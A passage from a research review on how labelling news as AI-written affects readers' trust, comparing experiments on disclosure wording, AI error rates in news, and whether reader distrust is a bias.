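The test statistic that Toff and Simon report, t = 3.7, gives a slightly higher figure:

d ≈ 2t / √N = 2 × 3.7 / √1,483 ≈ 0.19

The two results differ because the published averages are rounded, and the true gap was probably closer to 0.45 points than 0.4. With either figure, a randomly chosen reader who had not seen the label would have about a 55% chance of rating the outlet higher than one who had seen it.

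The experiment may slightly understate the penalty. Among people who left a comment, 18.6% of those who saw no label mentioned AI, compared with 33.6% of those who saw one. Toff and Simon suspect that the word "Intelligent" in the byline made some readers in the no-label group think of AI.

Ratings of the article itself were nearly the same with and without the label. On a four-point scale, perceived accuracy averaged 2.06 without the label and 2.03 with it. The difference in perceived fairness was just as small, and neither difference was statistically significant.

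Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted news and knew how journalists work. Toff and Simon measured this knowledge with four questions, such as what a press release is. The least knowledgeable readers showed no drop in trust, which suggests that ignorance about journalism doesn't explain the effect. This pattern is a problem for publishers because people who trust and understand news are presumably more likely to pay for it.

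The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the average drop. In the appendix to the preprint, Toff and Simon report that the differences by trust and by knowledge are statistically significant only when the analysis includes control variables. Only 1.8% of participants, about 27 people, got all four knowledge questions wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about the least informed readers.

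Listing sources may well reduce the trust lost to an AI label, and it has other merits, but the evidence for this effect is too uncertain for a publisher to rely on. The label lowered trust by 0.60 points without a source list and by about 0.29 points with one. Toff and Simon conclude that listing sources largely counteracts the label's effect. But the 0.31-point difference between the two drops has a standard error of 0.24, so chance could easily have produced it. An experiment of the same design would need roughly 7,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

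### Similar penalties and null results

The papers convert their results into percentages in different ways, so the figures are hard to compare. The table gives each drop as a percentage of the full range of the scale used, so a fall from the top of the scale to the bottom would be 100%.

| Experiment | Fieldwork | What people rated | Drop with AI label | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Longoni and colleagues, one kind of tag per person | Spring 2020 (inferred) | Accuracy of headlines | 0.076 | 2.5% |
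| Longoni and colleagues, both tags | Spring 2020 (inferred) | Accuracy of headlines | 0.145 | 4.8% |
| Altay and Gilardi, Study 1 | Aug–Sept 2023 | Accuracy of headlines | 0.21 | 4.2% |
| Toff and Simon | Autumn 2023 (inferred) | Trust in the outlet | 0.4 | 4.0% |
| Toff and Simon | Autumn 2023 (inferred) | Accuracy of the article | 0.03 (not significant) | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mid-2024 | Confidence in the article's accuracy | 0.163 | 4.1% |

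Most of the penalties fall between 2.5% and 5% of the scale, even though the experiments used different labels, topics and samples. The penalties show no obvious decline between 2020 and 2024, although differences in design could hide one. All the experiments predate today's models, and in mid-2024 many Britons still knew little about generative AI, so the size of the penalty may have changed since.

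Waddell (2026), in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*, randomly told 820 people that a human or an AI had written a story, and found no statistically significant effect on most of the outcomes. This is weaker evidence against a penalty than it may seem, because an experiment with about 410 people in each group has roughly a two in three chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17, and about a three in ten chance of detecting one of d = 0.1. If the true penalty is as small as the other experiments suggest, some well-run studies will miss it.

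Waddell also varied the topic, comparing data-focused stories with polarising ones, because earlier results had been inconsistent. Decision research suggests that readers should mind AI less in routine, data-based reports, but the news experiments give this only mixed support. Wang and Huang found a more negative effect on evaluations of social and political news than of environmental news. However, Graefe, Haim and colleagues found no difference between topics, and Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that the label did no more harm to a one-sided article than to a balanced one. In Toff and Simon's data, the label's negative effect looked largest for the *Barbie* story, the least political of the three, but the sample was too small to be sure.

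Wang and Huang also found a stronger negative effect on evaluations when a machine had in fact written the text. This seems to conflict with Altay and Gilardi's result for mislabelled human headlines. The age of the texts could be one reason. Many of the earlier experiments used template-based articles, unlike the headlines ChatGPT wrote, and readers may have disliked the prose as well as the byline.

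### Why trust and perceived accuracy can part ways

Toff and Simon mainly asked readers whether the article was accurate and whether the outlet was trustworthy. These judgments can differ, because a reader can believe every sentence of a story and still doubt that the outlet's next one will be right. Trust in an outlet also covers what it chooses to report and leave out, which nobody can judge from a single article.

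Readers also use different evidence to judge a story's accuracy and an outlet's trustworthiness. Someone reading about Hunter Biden's lawyers could compare the story with coverage they had already seen, and would probably find that it matched, but they could not tell from the text whether anyone at Intelligent Press would have caught a mistake. Toff and Simon argue that people who do not know an outlet rely on mental shortcuts, and that an AI label acts as a clue to how the organisation works. For many of their participants the clue was unfavourable, since 39.6% thought AI was worse than humans at writing news and only 11% thought it was better.

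The gap between general trust and specific judgements was much wider in Longoni and colleagues' first experiment. After rating the headlines, participants said how far they trusted the kind of reporter they had read about to write accurate headlines, and how capable they thought it was. AI reporters averaged 2.57 on a five-point scale and human reporters 3.30, a difference of about d = 0.78. The same participants' accuracy ratings differed by only 0.07. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because accuracy ratings also vary from headline to headline, and a wider spread makes d smaller. Even so, most of the distrust of AI reporters did not carry over into judgements of the headlines attributed to them.

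Measurement may also explain some of the divergence in Toff and Simon's results. Assuming groups of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy result runs from a drop of about 0.10 points to a rise of about 0.04, which includes the 0.076-point drop in Longoni and colleagues' first experiment. Among Toff and Simon's participants who saw no source list, the label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.09 points, which just missed the usual threshold for significance. Their experiment therefore does not rule out an effect on perceived accuracy that was too small for them to detect.

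The wording of the question matters too. Toff and Simon asked how accurate the article was. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked how much confidence people had in its accuracy, which is closer to asking whether they would rely on it. A reader who spots no errors but knows nothing about how the article was checked could reasonably rate it as accurate and still report little confidence in its accuracy. This difference in wording may explain why a label on a full article lowered the rating in one experiment but not clearly in the other.

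A familiar outlet could change the balance between trust and perceived accuracy. Readers had no past experience with Intelligent Press, so the label was one of the few things they knew about it. Regular readers of a real newspaper have read its articles for years, so one label might barely affect their trust. Or they might feel let down because they had assumed that its journalists wrote everything. A pilot study for *Effects of Human-GenAI Collaboration in News Production* (2026) used real outlets (AP, MSNBC and Fox News) and told readers how people and AI had worked together. It had only 181 participants, about 90 on each side of the main comparison, and a study of that size would miss an effect of d = 0.18 about three times in four.

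## Is distrust of AI-written news a mistake?

Calling the disclosure penalty a bias implies that readers who rate AI-written news lower are making a mistake. They could be rejecting a source that is more accurate than the one they prefer, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. They could be judging a machine more harshly than a reporter for the same error. Or they could be wrong about how the article was produced, for example by assuming that nobody read it before publication when an editor had revised it.

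Readers who rate identical text lower when it is labeled as AI-written may not be making any of these mistakes, because the label is also evidence about who checked the story and who is accountable if it is wrong.

### When a harsher reaction is fair

Sunstein and Gaffe list "asymmetrical forgiveness" of human and algorithmic errors among the causes of algorithm aversion. This asymmetry can be reasonable, because the same error can be a sign of more future errors when software makes it than when a person does. A reporter who misreads a council's budget table has probably misread only that table, while software with the same fault may misread the table of every council it covers.

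Tests of AI systems give this worry some support. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots from four companies often made similar mistakes about Hindi-language news. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that hallucinations, which are plausible but unsupported statements, tended to cluster. Answers from Google's Gemini that contained any hallucinations contained four on average. A reader who spots one error in an AI-written article therefore has some reason to suspect more. Neither study measured whether reporters' errors also cluster, so a harsher reaction to AI may be fair but has not been shown to be.

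It is easier to show that readers have false beliefs about how a text was written. When Altay and Gilardi put AI labels on human-written headlines, participants who rated them lower were wrong about the author, but only because the researchers had misled them. Outside the laboratory, a vague label can also mislead readers if they take it to mean that no human was involved. A clearer label might be enough to correct that belief.

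### A worked example

Suppose a reader believes that 90% of edited stories by human reporters are accurate, but only 80% of stories that an AI system publishes without supervision. The reader then reads a story that seems right, because the figures add up and nothing contradicts other coverage. If accurate stories seem right three times as often as inaccurate ones, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence, triples the odds that the story is accurate.

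| | Belief before reading | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Edited human story** | 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 27/28, or about 96% |
| **Unsupervised AI story** | 80% | 4 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 12/13, or about 92% |

The reader treats the text the same way in both cases but ends up four points less confident in the AI story. Assuming the 90% is right, this gap is an error only if the 80% is wrong. If unsupervised AI stories were accurate 90% of the time, the reader should be 96% confident in both stories.

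The label should matter less when readers can tell more about a story's accuracy from its text. If accurate and inaccurate stories read alike, reading a story would not change the odds that it was accurate, and the gap would stay at ten points. If accurate stories seemed right thirty times as often as inaccurate ones, the gap would shrink to about half a point. A label should therefore matter more on a bare headline than on a long article whose sources readers can look up.

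The example also assumes that a convincing text is equally good evidence whoever wrote it, which may be too generous to AI. Reporters who don't understand a story may write it badly, but a language model can write fluently even when it gets the facts wrong. If a convincing AI text multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the reader would end with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%.

The four-point gap is about the size of the penalties in the news experiments, most of which were between 2.5% and 5% of the rating scale. Readers who consistently had modest doubts about unsupervised stories could produce a penalty of that size. The match does not show that participants reasoned this way, because a rating is not a probability.

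### How often AI systems get the news wrong

Most measurements of AI accuracy on news concern assistants, the chatbots that answer people's questions. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an evaluation it organised with the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

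The 45% includes answers with problems other than factual errors. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of answers), such as a citation that did not support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

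The German broadcaster DW (2025) reported that the journalists did not know which assistant had produced each answer. This makes the comparison between assistants fairer, but the journalists assessed no human-written answers, so we cannot tell from the study whether a reporter would have done better.

Accuracy also changes quickly. Among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, but other teams have since tested newer systems.

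Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. The chatbots averaged 88.1%, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6%. These scores somewhat overstate the chatbots' accuracy. In a one-day check, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% when the researchers removed the answer options. When questions contained a subtle false premise, as a reader's question easily might, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions got 19% to 70% right.

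Over 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong source or no useful source. When it found the right one, it usually gave the right answer. A reporter can supply the documents, but this doesn't prevent all errors. Hagar and colleagues gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States, and 12 of the 40 answers still contained a hallucination. Most of these were misreadings, such as overinterpreting a document or presenting one senator's opinion as fact, and few involved invented facts. The sample is small, but an editor who checks only names and numbers would miss such misreadings.

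Summaries of a single article seem to stay closer to the source. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, examined 41,331 summaries from three web browsers, using a language model to compare each sentence with the original article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. The error rate is 2.5% if those sentences are not counted as errors and 17.2% if they are.

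Other tests have had mixed results. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of 12,542 chatbot answers, with rates ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. The company used AI judges that agreed with its experts 86% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact repeatedly asked chatbots the same 22 questions over ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current.

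AI can also be the better of two sources. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes how the broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. Someone who avoided the chatbots and used a search engine would have been making the strict kind of mistake, though the test did not compare chatbots with journalists.

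### AI-written articles in newspapers

No editor checks an AI assistant's answers before readers see them, so the assistant's error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of articles that a newsroom has checked. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) studied published news instead. They ran 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated.

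The team then manually reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quote or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-flagged articles and 5 of the others. Given the sample sizes, the true share could plausibly be from 32% to 51% for the AI-flagged articles and from 2% to 11% for the others, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

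If every article with a hallucinated claim counts as inaccurate, the starting beliefs in the worked example should be 59% for AI stories and 95% for human-written ones. Reading a convincing story should raise these to about 81% and 98%. On these figures, the reader who started at 80% trusted AI stories too much.

The 41% is still an uncertain estimate for AI-written news in general. It depends on a detector made by a company that employs some of the researchers, although an independent test they cite found a false positive rate of only 0.08%. AI use was also more common at smaller newspapers (9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones). Some of the extra errors may therefore come from newsrooms that have few people to check articles, whoever writes them.

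Articles that carry an AI label may also differ from those behind the 41%. In a separate sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed the use of AI, so most of the articles behind the 41% probably had no label either. Publishers that disclose AI use may check the results more carefully than those that hide it. If so, readers who apply the 41% to labelled articles are judging the more honest publishers by the record of the others.

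We can't estimate an error rate from individual failures, but they show why readers might care about more than errors. Russell and colleagues identified one newspaper, the *Argonaut*, as entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters, and found AI-generated replies in *Dear Annie*, a popular advice column. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reproduces an April 2024 notice from *The State Press*, a student newspaper in Arizona, explaining why it had retracted stories over the use of generative AI. The newspaper's leadership had a "zero-tolerance policy" on such use in published content. Readers of the *Argonaut* or *Dear Annie* could reasonably object even if every sentence were true, because they were mistaken about who wrote what they were reading.

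### Blind comparisons of quality

In May 2024, 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland rated news texts before learning who or what wrote them. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this blind comparison. An earlier version of the paper was titled "Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality".

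Each participant read two excerpts of up to 150 words about Swiss politics. One group read articles from the public broadcaster SRF. A second read versions that ChatGPT had rewritten from the full articles. A third read articles that ChatGPT had generated from only the original headline and opening summary. Participants rated the excerpts from 1 to 5 on adjectives such as "coherent", "enjoyable" and "fair", and the researchers combined these ratings into scores for expertise, readability and credibility.

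The three groups gave the articles almost the same quality scores. Differences from the human-written articles ranged from d = −0.05 to d = 0.11. A further test ruled out differences larger than 0.2 points on the five-point scale, so the study did not miss a large gap because of its small sample.

Participants learned how the articles had been produced only after rating them. Those who had read AI versions then became more willing to continue reading than those who had read human-written ones. The difference was 0.57 points for the rewritten articles (d = 0.53) and 0.70 for the fully generated ones (d = 0.61). Gilardi and colleagues suspect that participants were curious and may have wanted to look for traces of AI in the text they had just rated. Willingness to read AI-generated news in the future did not differ significantly between the groups, though the experiment could not rule out a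 small difference.

The groups had rated the articles equally, so perceived quality cannot explain the greater willingness to continue reading. For these excerpts, that supports the earlier title. But participants were rating their impressions, so the result does not show that people who avoid AI-written news are mistaken. ChatGPT wrote the fully generated articles without seeing the original reporting and had to supply most of the detail itself, yet readers found these articles as credible as SRF's journalism.

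That result is a reason for readers to take labels seriously. If people cannot tell from the text whether an article is based on reporting, reading it should change their confidence very little, and they should rely more on what they know about its origin.

### Preferences that cannot be mistaken

Some people avoid AI-written news for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A reader may want journalists to be paid, or may prefer to hear about a flood from someone who went to see it. Lower error rates would not show that these preferences are mistaken.

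Sunstein and Gaffe include a desire for agency and moral or emotional objections among the causes of algorithm aversion, and accept that using algorithms may have benefits and drawbacks beyond accuracy. Gilardi and colleagues cite research which found that people's willingness to pay for AI-generated news depends partly on what they expect of journalistic labour and human oversight.

Preferences can still rest on false beliefs. Someone might boycott a newspaper's automated weather reports to protect reporters' jobs, not knowing that no reporter ever wrote them and that the savings pay for a court correspondent. The objection was partly a mistake if the reader would drop the boycott on learning this, but not if they would continue it because they believe machines should not write news at all.

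Readers' values are a good reason to be less willing to read or pay for AI-written news, and so to cancel a subscription or prefer a different outlet, but they are a poor reason to rate an article as less accurate. A participant who gives a labelled article a low accuracy score as a protest is not answering the question the researchers asked.

### The case for calling it a bias

Critics of readers' distrust can point out that readers penalize news labeled as AI-written even when the label has no connection with the truth. This argument doesn't require AI to be more accurate than journalists. In Altay and Gilardi's first study, AI-written headlines were as likely to be true as human-written ones, but the label reduced belief in both true and false headlines. True stories lost some credibility, and readers got no help in telling true headlines from false ones.

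Many readers also seem to have no settled estimate of how reliable AI is. In the experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, a short briefing was enough to shrink the penalty, whereas a considered judgement about error rates should be harder to change.

Distrust can also spread to stories that don't deserve it. Russell and colleagues found that AI use was highest in weather reports and comparatively low in coverage of war and crime. Advance Publications, a large newspaper owner, relies heavily on AI for weather and discloses it. A reader who doubts a labelled forecast because a chatbot once got a question about Yemen wrong is generalising from a much harder task.

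### The case against

One defense of readers is that participants in Altay and Gilardi's study could not have known that the researchers had balanced true and false headlines. A rule of thumb that works in ordinary life can fail in an experiment that removes the pattern it relies on. Outside the experiment, the most direct comparison of published articles found hallucinated claims about eight times as often in AI-flagged articles as in human-written ones. The penalties in the news experiments look small next to that difference.

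A human byline also gives readers someone to hold responsible. Luis Jiménez of the EBU's Eurovision News, quoted in Advanced Television, argues that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences". He was talking about AI assistants, which compete for audiences with the broadcasters he represents, but his point also applies to a newspaper that publishes automated stories under no name or a false one. Readers who trust such a story less are responding to a real loss of information.

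On current evidence, the defenders of distrust have the better argument about unsupervised AI stories. Nobody has shown that these are as accurate as edited journalism, and the best available comparison suggests they are much less accurate. The critics have a stronger case on routine reports from reliable data and on AI-assisted articles that an editor has properly checked. Readers who distrust those as much as unsupervised stories are probably making a mistake, but a label that says only "AI-generated" gives them no way to avoid it.

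## Experiments on how the disclosure is worded and how much it explains

If an AI label lowers readers' trust because of what they assume it means, a publisher could lose less trust by explaining what the AI did. To test this, researchers have to compare disclosures with each other and with no disclosure, because a full explanation can reduce trust in the publisher less than a bare label does but still reduce it.

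### Defining "AI-generated"

The clearest test is the second study by Altay and Gilardi, who recruited 3,003 people in the United States and Britain in March 2024. Participants rated ten headlines for accuracy and for how likely they were to share them. A control group saw no labels. In the other four groups, every AI-written headline had the label "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence", and the groups differed only in what they had read about its meaning:

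- **No definition:** Participants had only the label to go on.
- **Weak:** A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI made it clearer and adapted it to the outlet's style.
- **Medium:** A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- **Strong:** AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points on the six-point scales when it had no definition and by 0.08 points with the strong definition. When people read the weak or medium definition, and so knew that a journalist had been involved, the label did not lower ratings by a statistically significant amount. Their ratings were 0.14 and 0.11 points higher, respectively, than those in the group with no definition.

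The medium definition is the most interesting for publishers because it discloses that AI wrote the draft. It doesn't state that anyone checked it, although the word "first" implies that somebody worked on the draft afterwards.

Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless told otherwise, but participants' own answers were less clear-cut. When asked what an AI label usually means, those who had read no definition agreed most with "AI wrote the whole article" (5.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also tended to agree with milder meanings, such as a first draft or a summary (4.77). They mostly doubted that AI had picked the topic (3.29). An unexplained label may therefore reduce an article's credibility partly because readers can't rule out that AI wrote all of it.

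These differences are small, at less than 3% of the scale's range, and among Americans only the weak definition did significantly better than none. Participants also had to answer a question about the definition and then reread it, so they gave it far more attention than readers give a newspaper's label. In a nine-country survey reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an average of only 24% of people recalled seeing any AI label in the past week.

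### "Generated", "assisted" or "influenced"

A publisher can also put the explanation into the label. In October 2025, Merle, Schneider and Krueger showed 415 Americans a story of about 120 words on a fashion trend, presented as either a Reuters article or a company's blog post (*Are all uses of AI created equal?*, 2026). The label called the story AI-generated, AI-assisted or AI-influenced, and a footnote explained the terms. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the story's credibility at an average of 3.85 when it was labelled AI-generated, 4.41 when AI-assisted and 5.03 when AI-influenced.

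The gap of 1.18 points between the extremes is about 20% of the scale's range, several times the penalties in most news experiments. Part of it may come from the measure, because participants rated whether the story was authentic as well as believable and accurate. Someone can call an AI-generated story inauthentic without doubting its facts. The researchers also excluded people who could not recall the label or the format, so the result applies to attentive readers. And because nobody saw the story without a label, the experiment can't show whether "AI-influenced" itself lowers ratings.

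The choice of label made no significant difference to ratings of the source. This experiment compared AI labels with each other. Toff and Simon compared a label with no label, and their result looks like the reverse, because the outlet lost trust while the article's perceived accuracy barely moved. Both results would make sense if an outlet loses trust for using AI at all and an article loses credibility according to how much AI contributed.

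Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that participants' self-rated skill with AI mattered less than the researchers had expected. The way of working that each of the three labels described mattered more. The footnote presented the labels as different ways of working, so people who preferred "influenced" were probably responding to the larger human role it described. A publisher that used that label for an article AI had mostly written would gain credibility by misleading its readers.

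### Adding detail one step at a time

Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes two experiments and a reader survey by Trusting News, which advises newsrooms, and Benjamin Toff. In the first experiment, 3,995 Americans each read one of four stories from an invented outlet. Some saw no label, and some saw a label stating that the outlet had not used AI. The rest learned that it had, and the researchers varied how much more the label told them:

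1. Only that the outlet had used AI
2. How it had used AI
3. How it had used AI, and that a human had reviewed the work
4. How and why it had used AI, and that a human had reviewed the work

People's confidence in the outlet rose as the label included more of this information, but it was still highest among those who saw no label or the "no AI" label.

More detailed labels softened the reaction to AI disclosure mainly among readers who knew how journalism works or who generally trusted news. These readers started with the most confidence in the outlet and reacted worst to disclosure. People who distrusted news had little confidence in the outlet whichever label they saw. Toff and Simon had found a similar pattern on weaker evidence, and this experiment had more than twice as many participants.

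The type of AI use had a less predictable effect. Labels about transcribing interviews or analysing documents lowered trust by a small but statistically significant amount, while the drop for AI-written first drafts was not significant. Drafting should have lowered trust the most if readers cared only about how much of the text AI wrote. *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) also compared uses, in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of what people evaluate. The 683 participants found news less trustworthy with every task-specific disclosure tested, by varying amounts.

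### Replies from newsrooms' own readers

For the survey, ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put disclosures on real stories, each with a link to a questionnaire. A journalist had reviewed all the AI-assisted content, and most of the disclosures included this fact. Readers reported whether the label made them "more or less likely to trust the story". Forty-two per cent said less likely and 30% said more likely. The other 28% presumably reported no change or were unsure.

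These percentages are a poor estimate of how the average reader reacts. People chose whether to follow the link, and those with strong feelings about AI had more reason to. Thirty per cent thought news organisations should never use AI, and 80% had at least a bachelor's degree. There was also no comparison group, so readers had to guess how much they would have trusted the story without the label.

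The survey is more useful for showing how divided readers are. An experiment that reports only an average drop in trust would hide the people whose trust rises. About 47% of respondents felt positive about the information in the label and 32% felt negative, so some people evidently liked being told about AI use but still trusted the story less.

### When a longer disclosure lowered trust

The main evidence against detailed disclosures comes from *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, for which Pooja Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people around a research campus. They varied the level of disclosure (none, one line, detailed), the kind of news (politics, lifestyle) and the level of AI involvement (low, high) in a 3 × 2 × 2 design.

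Each participant read 12 short articles in three sessions. The first session had no disclosures. In the second and third, one group saw one-line disclosures and the other group saw detailed ones. ChatGPT had made small changes to the articles in one of these two sessions and had written most of the text in the other.

The one-line disclosures had 12 or 22 words, and the detailed ones had about 60. The detailed versions listed what the AI tool had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article, affirmed the outlet's commitment to principles such as transparency, and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers told participants to read the disclosure before the article, and excluded six people who missed or skipped at least one. That left 34 participants, two fewer than the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect.

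Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was. These ratings gave a trust score from 3 to 15, and participants later rated the outlet the same way. They could also spend a token to see an article's source, and after each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Trust in political articles** | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
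| **Trust in lifestyle articles** | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| **Trust in the outlet** | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| **Tokens spent per article** | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| **Would subscribe** | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Detailed disclosure clearly lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. Trust in political articles hardly changed, and trust in the outlet was about the same as with no disclosure.

The large drop in willingness to subscribe is based on very few people. The published shares imply that 16 participants saw one-line disclosures and 18 saw detailed ones. In the detailed group, 6 of the 18 would have subscribed after the session with little AI involvement and 4 after the session with a lot. Only the result for a lot of AI involvement differed significantly from the session without disclosures, in which 17 of 34 would have subscribed.

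Another problem is that everyone read the articles without disclosures first. Participants believed their tokens were limited, so they had a reason to save some for later, and eight mentioned spending one because they had reached the last article. Source-checking might therefore have increased even without disclosures. It was also an imperfect sign of distrust, since more people said they checked sources out of interest in the topic (22) than for reasons of trust (19). But the order of the sessions can't explain differences between one-line and detailed disclosures, because both came in the later sessions.

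Prajod and colleagues suggest that the detailed disclosures overloaded readers with information. But these disclosures also revealed more AI use, so readers may have been reacting to that rather than to the length. For the lightly edited articles, the one-line version mentioned only an "extra layer" of editing, while the detailed version listed help with structure, language and fact-checking.

### Statements that a human checked the work

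A statement that an editor reviewed an AI-assisted article should help if readers worry that nobody checked it, and it did help in the Trusting News experiment. Research outside journalism is less encouraging. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed using AI at work were trusted less. The tasks ranged from communications to analytics and art, and the people disclosing included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

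Trust fell even when softer disclosures said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) offers an explanation based on what people expect of each other at work. In the experiments, disclosing AI use made people's way of working seem less typical and made them seem less committed to the job. It also made their work seem less authentic, meaning less a reflection of their own judgement.

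A statement of human review addresses only part of this. A manager who reads one learns that a subordinate checked the report, but also that the subordinate did not write all of it. Newspaper readers probably care less about how hard a reporter worked and more about whether the story is right, so the same statement could reassure them more. That would fit the Trusting News result, but no experiment here directly compares workplace reports with news.

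### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing disclosures with different things. The table separates the two comparisons.

| Experiment | Fuller disclosure compared with a short AI label | Fuller disclosure compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, weak and medium definitions | Higher ratings | No significant difference |
| Trusting News, first experiment | More confidence in the outlet | Less confidence in the outlet |
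| *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, lifestyle articles | Less trust | Less trust |
| *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, political articles | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |

Schilke and Reimann's result belongs in the last column. They found that people who disclosed AI use with a reassuring statement were trusted less than people who disclosed nothing, which is compatible with the Trusting News finding that reassurance helps compared with a bare label. The findings do conflict in the middle column, where detail helped in two large experiments but hurt for one kind of article in a small one.

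Readers' earlier assumptions could explain some of this. An explanation would raise trust when the process it describes is better than readers had assumed, and lower it when the process is worse. The label "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" lets readers imagine that no journalist was involved, so learning that a journalist chose the topic and supplied the sources would reassure them. A line about an extra layer of editing suggests very little AI use, so a list of three separate uses would reveal more than they expected.

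This doesn't explain everything. For the articles that ChatGPT had mostly written, the one-line disclosure already stated that AI had "largely generated" them, and the detailed version added that human editors had reviewed them. Mentioning human review should have reassured readers, but 6 of 16 people would have subscribed after the short version and only 4 of 18 after the long one. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

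The experiments also presented the explanation differently. Altay and Gilardi's participants read a definition before they began and then saw only short labels. In the smaller experiment, the group with detailed disclosures saw an explanatory paragraph above each article, eight times in all, and each paragraph was about a fifth as long as the article. The line about the outlet's principles may also have sounded like public relations. Because every detailed disclosure contained all the elements, the experiment can't show which of them did harm. The Trusting News team added elements in steps, so its result is easier to interpret.

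The two experiments in which explanation helped had almost 7,000 participants in total, compared with 34 in the one where it hurt. The evidence therefore favours telling readers briefly what AI did and what a journalist did. It does not yet show that a long disclosure is harmful in itself. Toff and Simon's source list also added detail and appeared to help, though that result could have been due to chance.

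### Detail on demand and where to put it

One way to avoid long disclosures is to let readers choose how much to read. When Prajod and colleagues showed participants a detailed disclosure and a one-line version, 22 preferred the detailed one and 11 the single line, but 8 of those 11 suggested a short disclosure that readers could expand.

In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, Prajod argues for this approach, called detail on demand. She argues that a one-line disclosure avoids the loss of trust but tells readers only that AI was involved, not how, so they search the text for signs of it. If readers scroll past a long disclosure, the outlet can look transparent without having informed anyone.

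Participants also suggested highlighting the main AI tasks in a longer text, describing AI use once for the whole outlet, showing the proportion of AI work as a coloured bar, displaying a seal for responsible use, and adding a "no AI used" label. Prajod drew mock-ups of all of these but did not test them in the experiment. The coloured bar would be hard to make accurate, because there is no obvious way to decide what percentage of the work AI did when it suggested the angle and a reporter wrote every sentence.

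The second Trusting News experiment shows that readers may not notice detail offered on demand. It used real stories from USA Today and the Swiss outlet Swissinfo, and its 2,008 participants saw the disclosure in different places. More than 80% noticed it at the bottom of the article or in the sidebar. When they had to hover the cursor to reveal it, an average of 44% noticed it, and only 26% noticed it on the translated story.

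Trusting News suggests that a disclosure readers must click on could be a "happy medium", partly because it would not attract unwanted attention. But if a button preserves trust because most people never see it, it does not solve the problem Prajod describes. A visible line such as "AI translated this article and an editor checked it", with a button for more detail, would at least give everyone the main facts.

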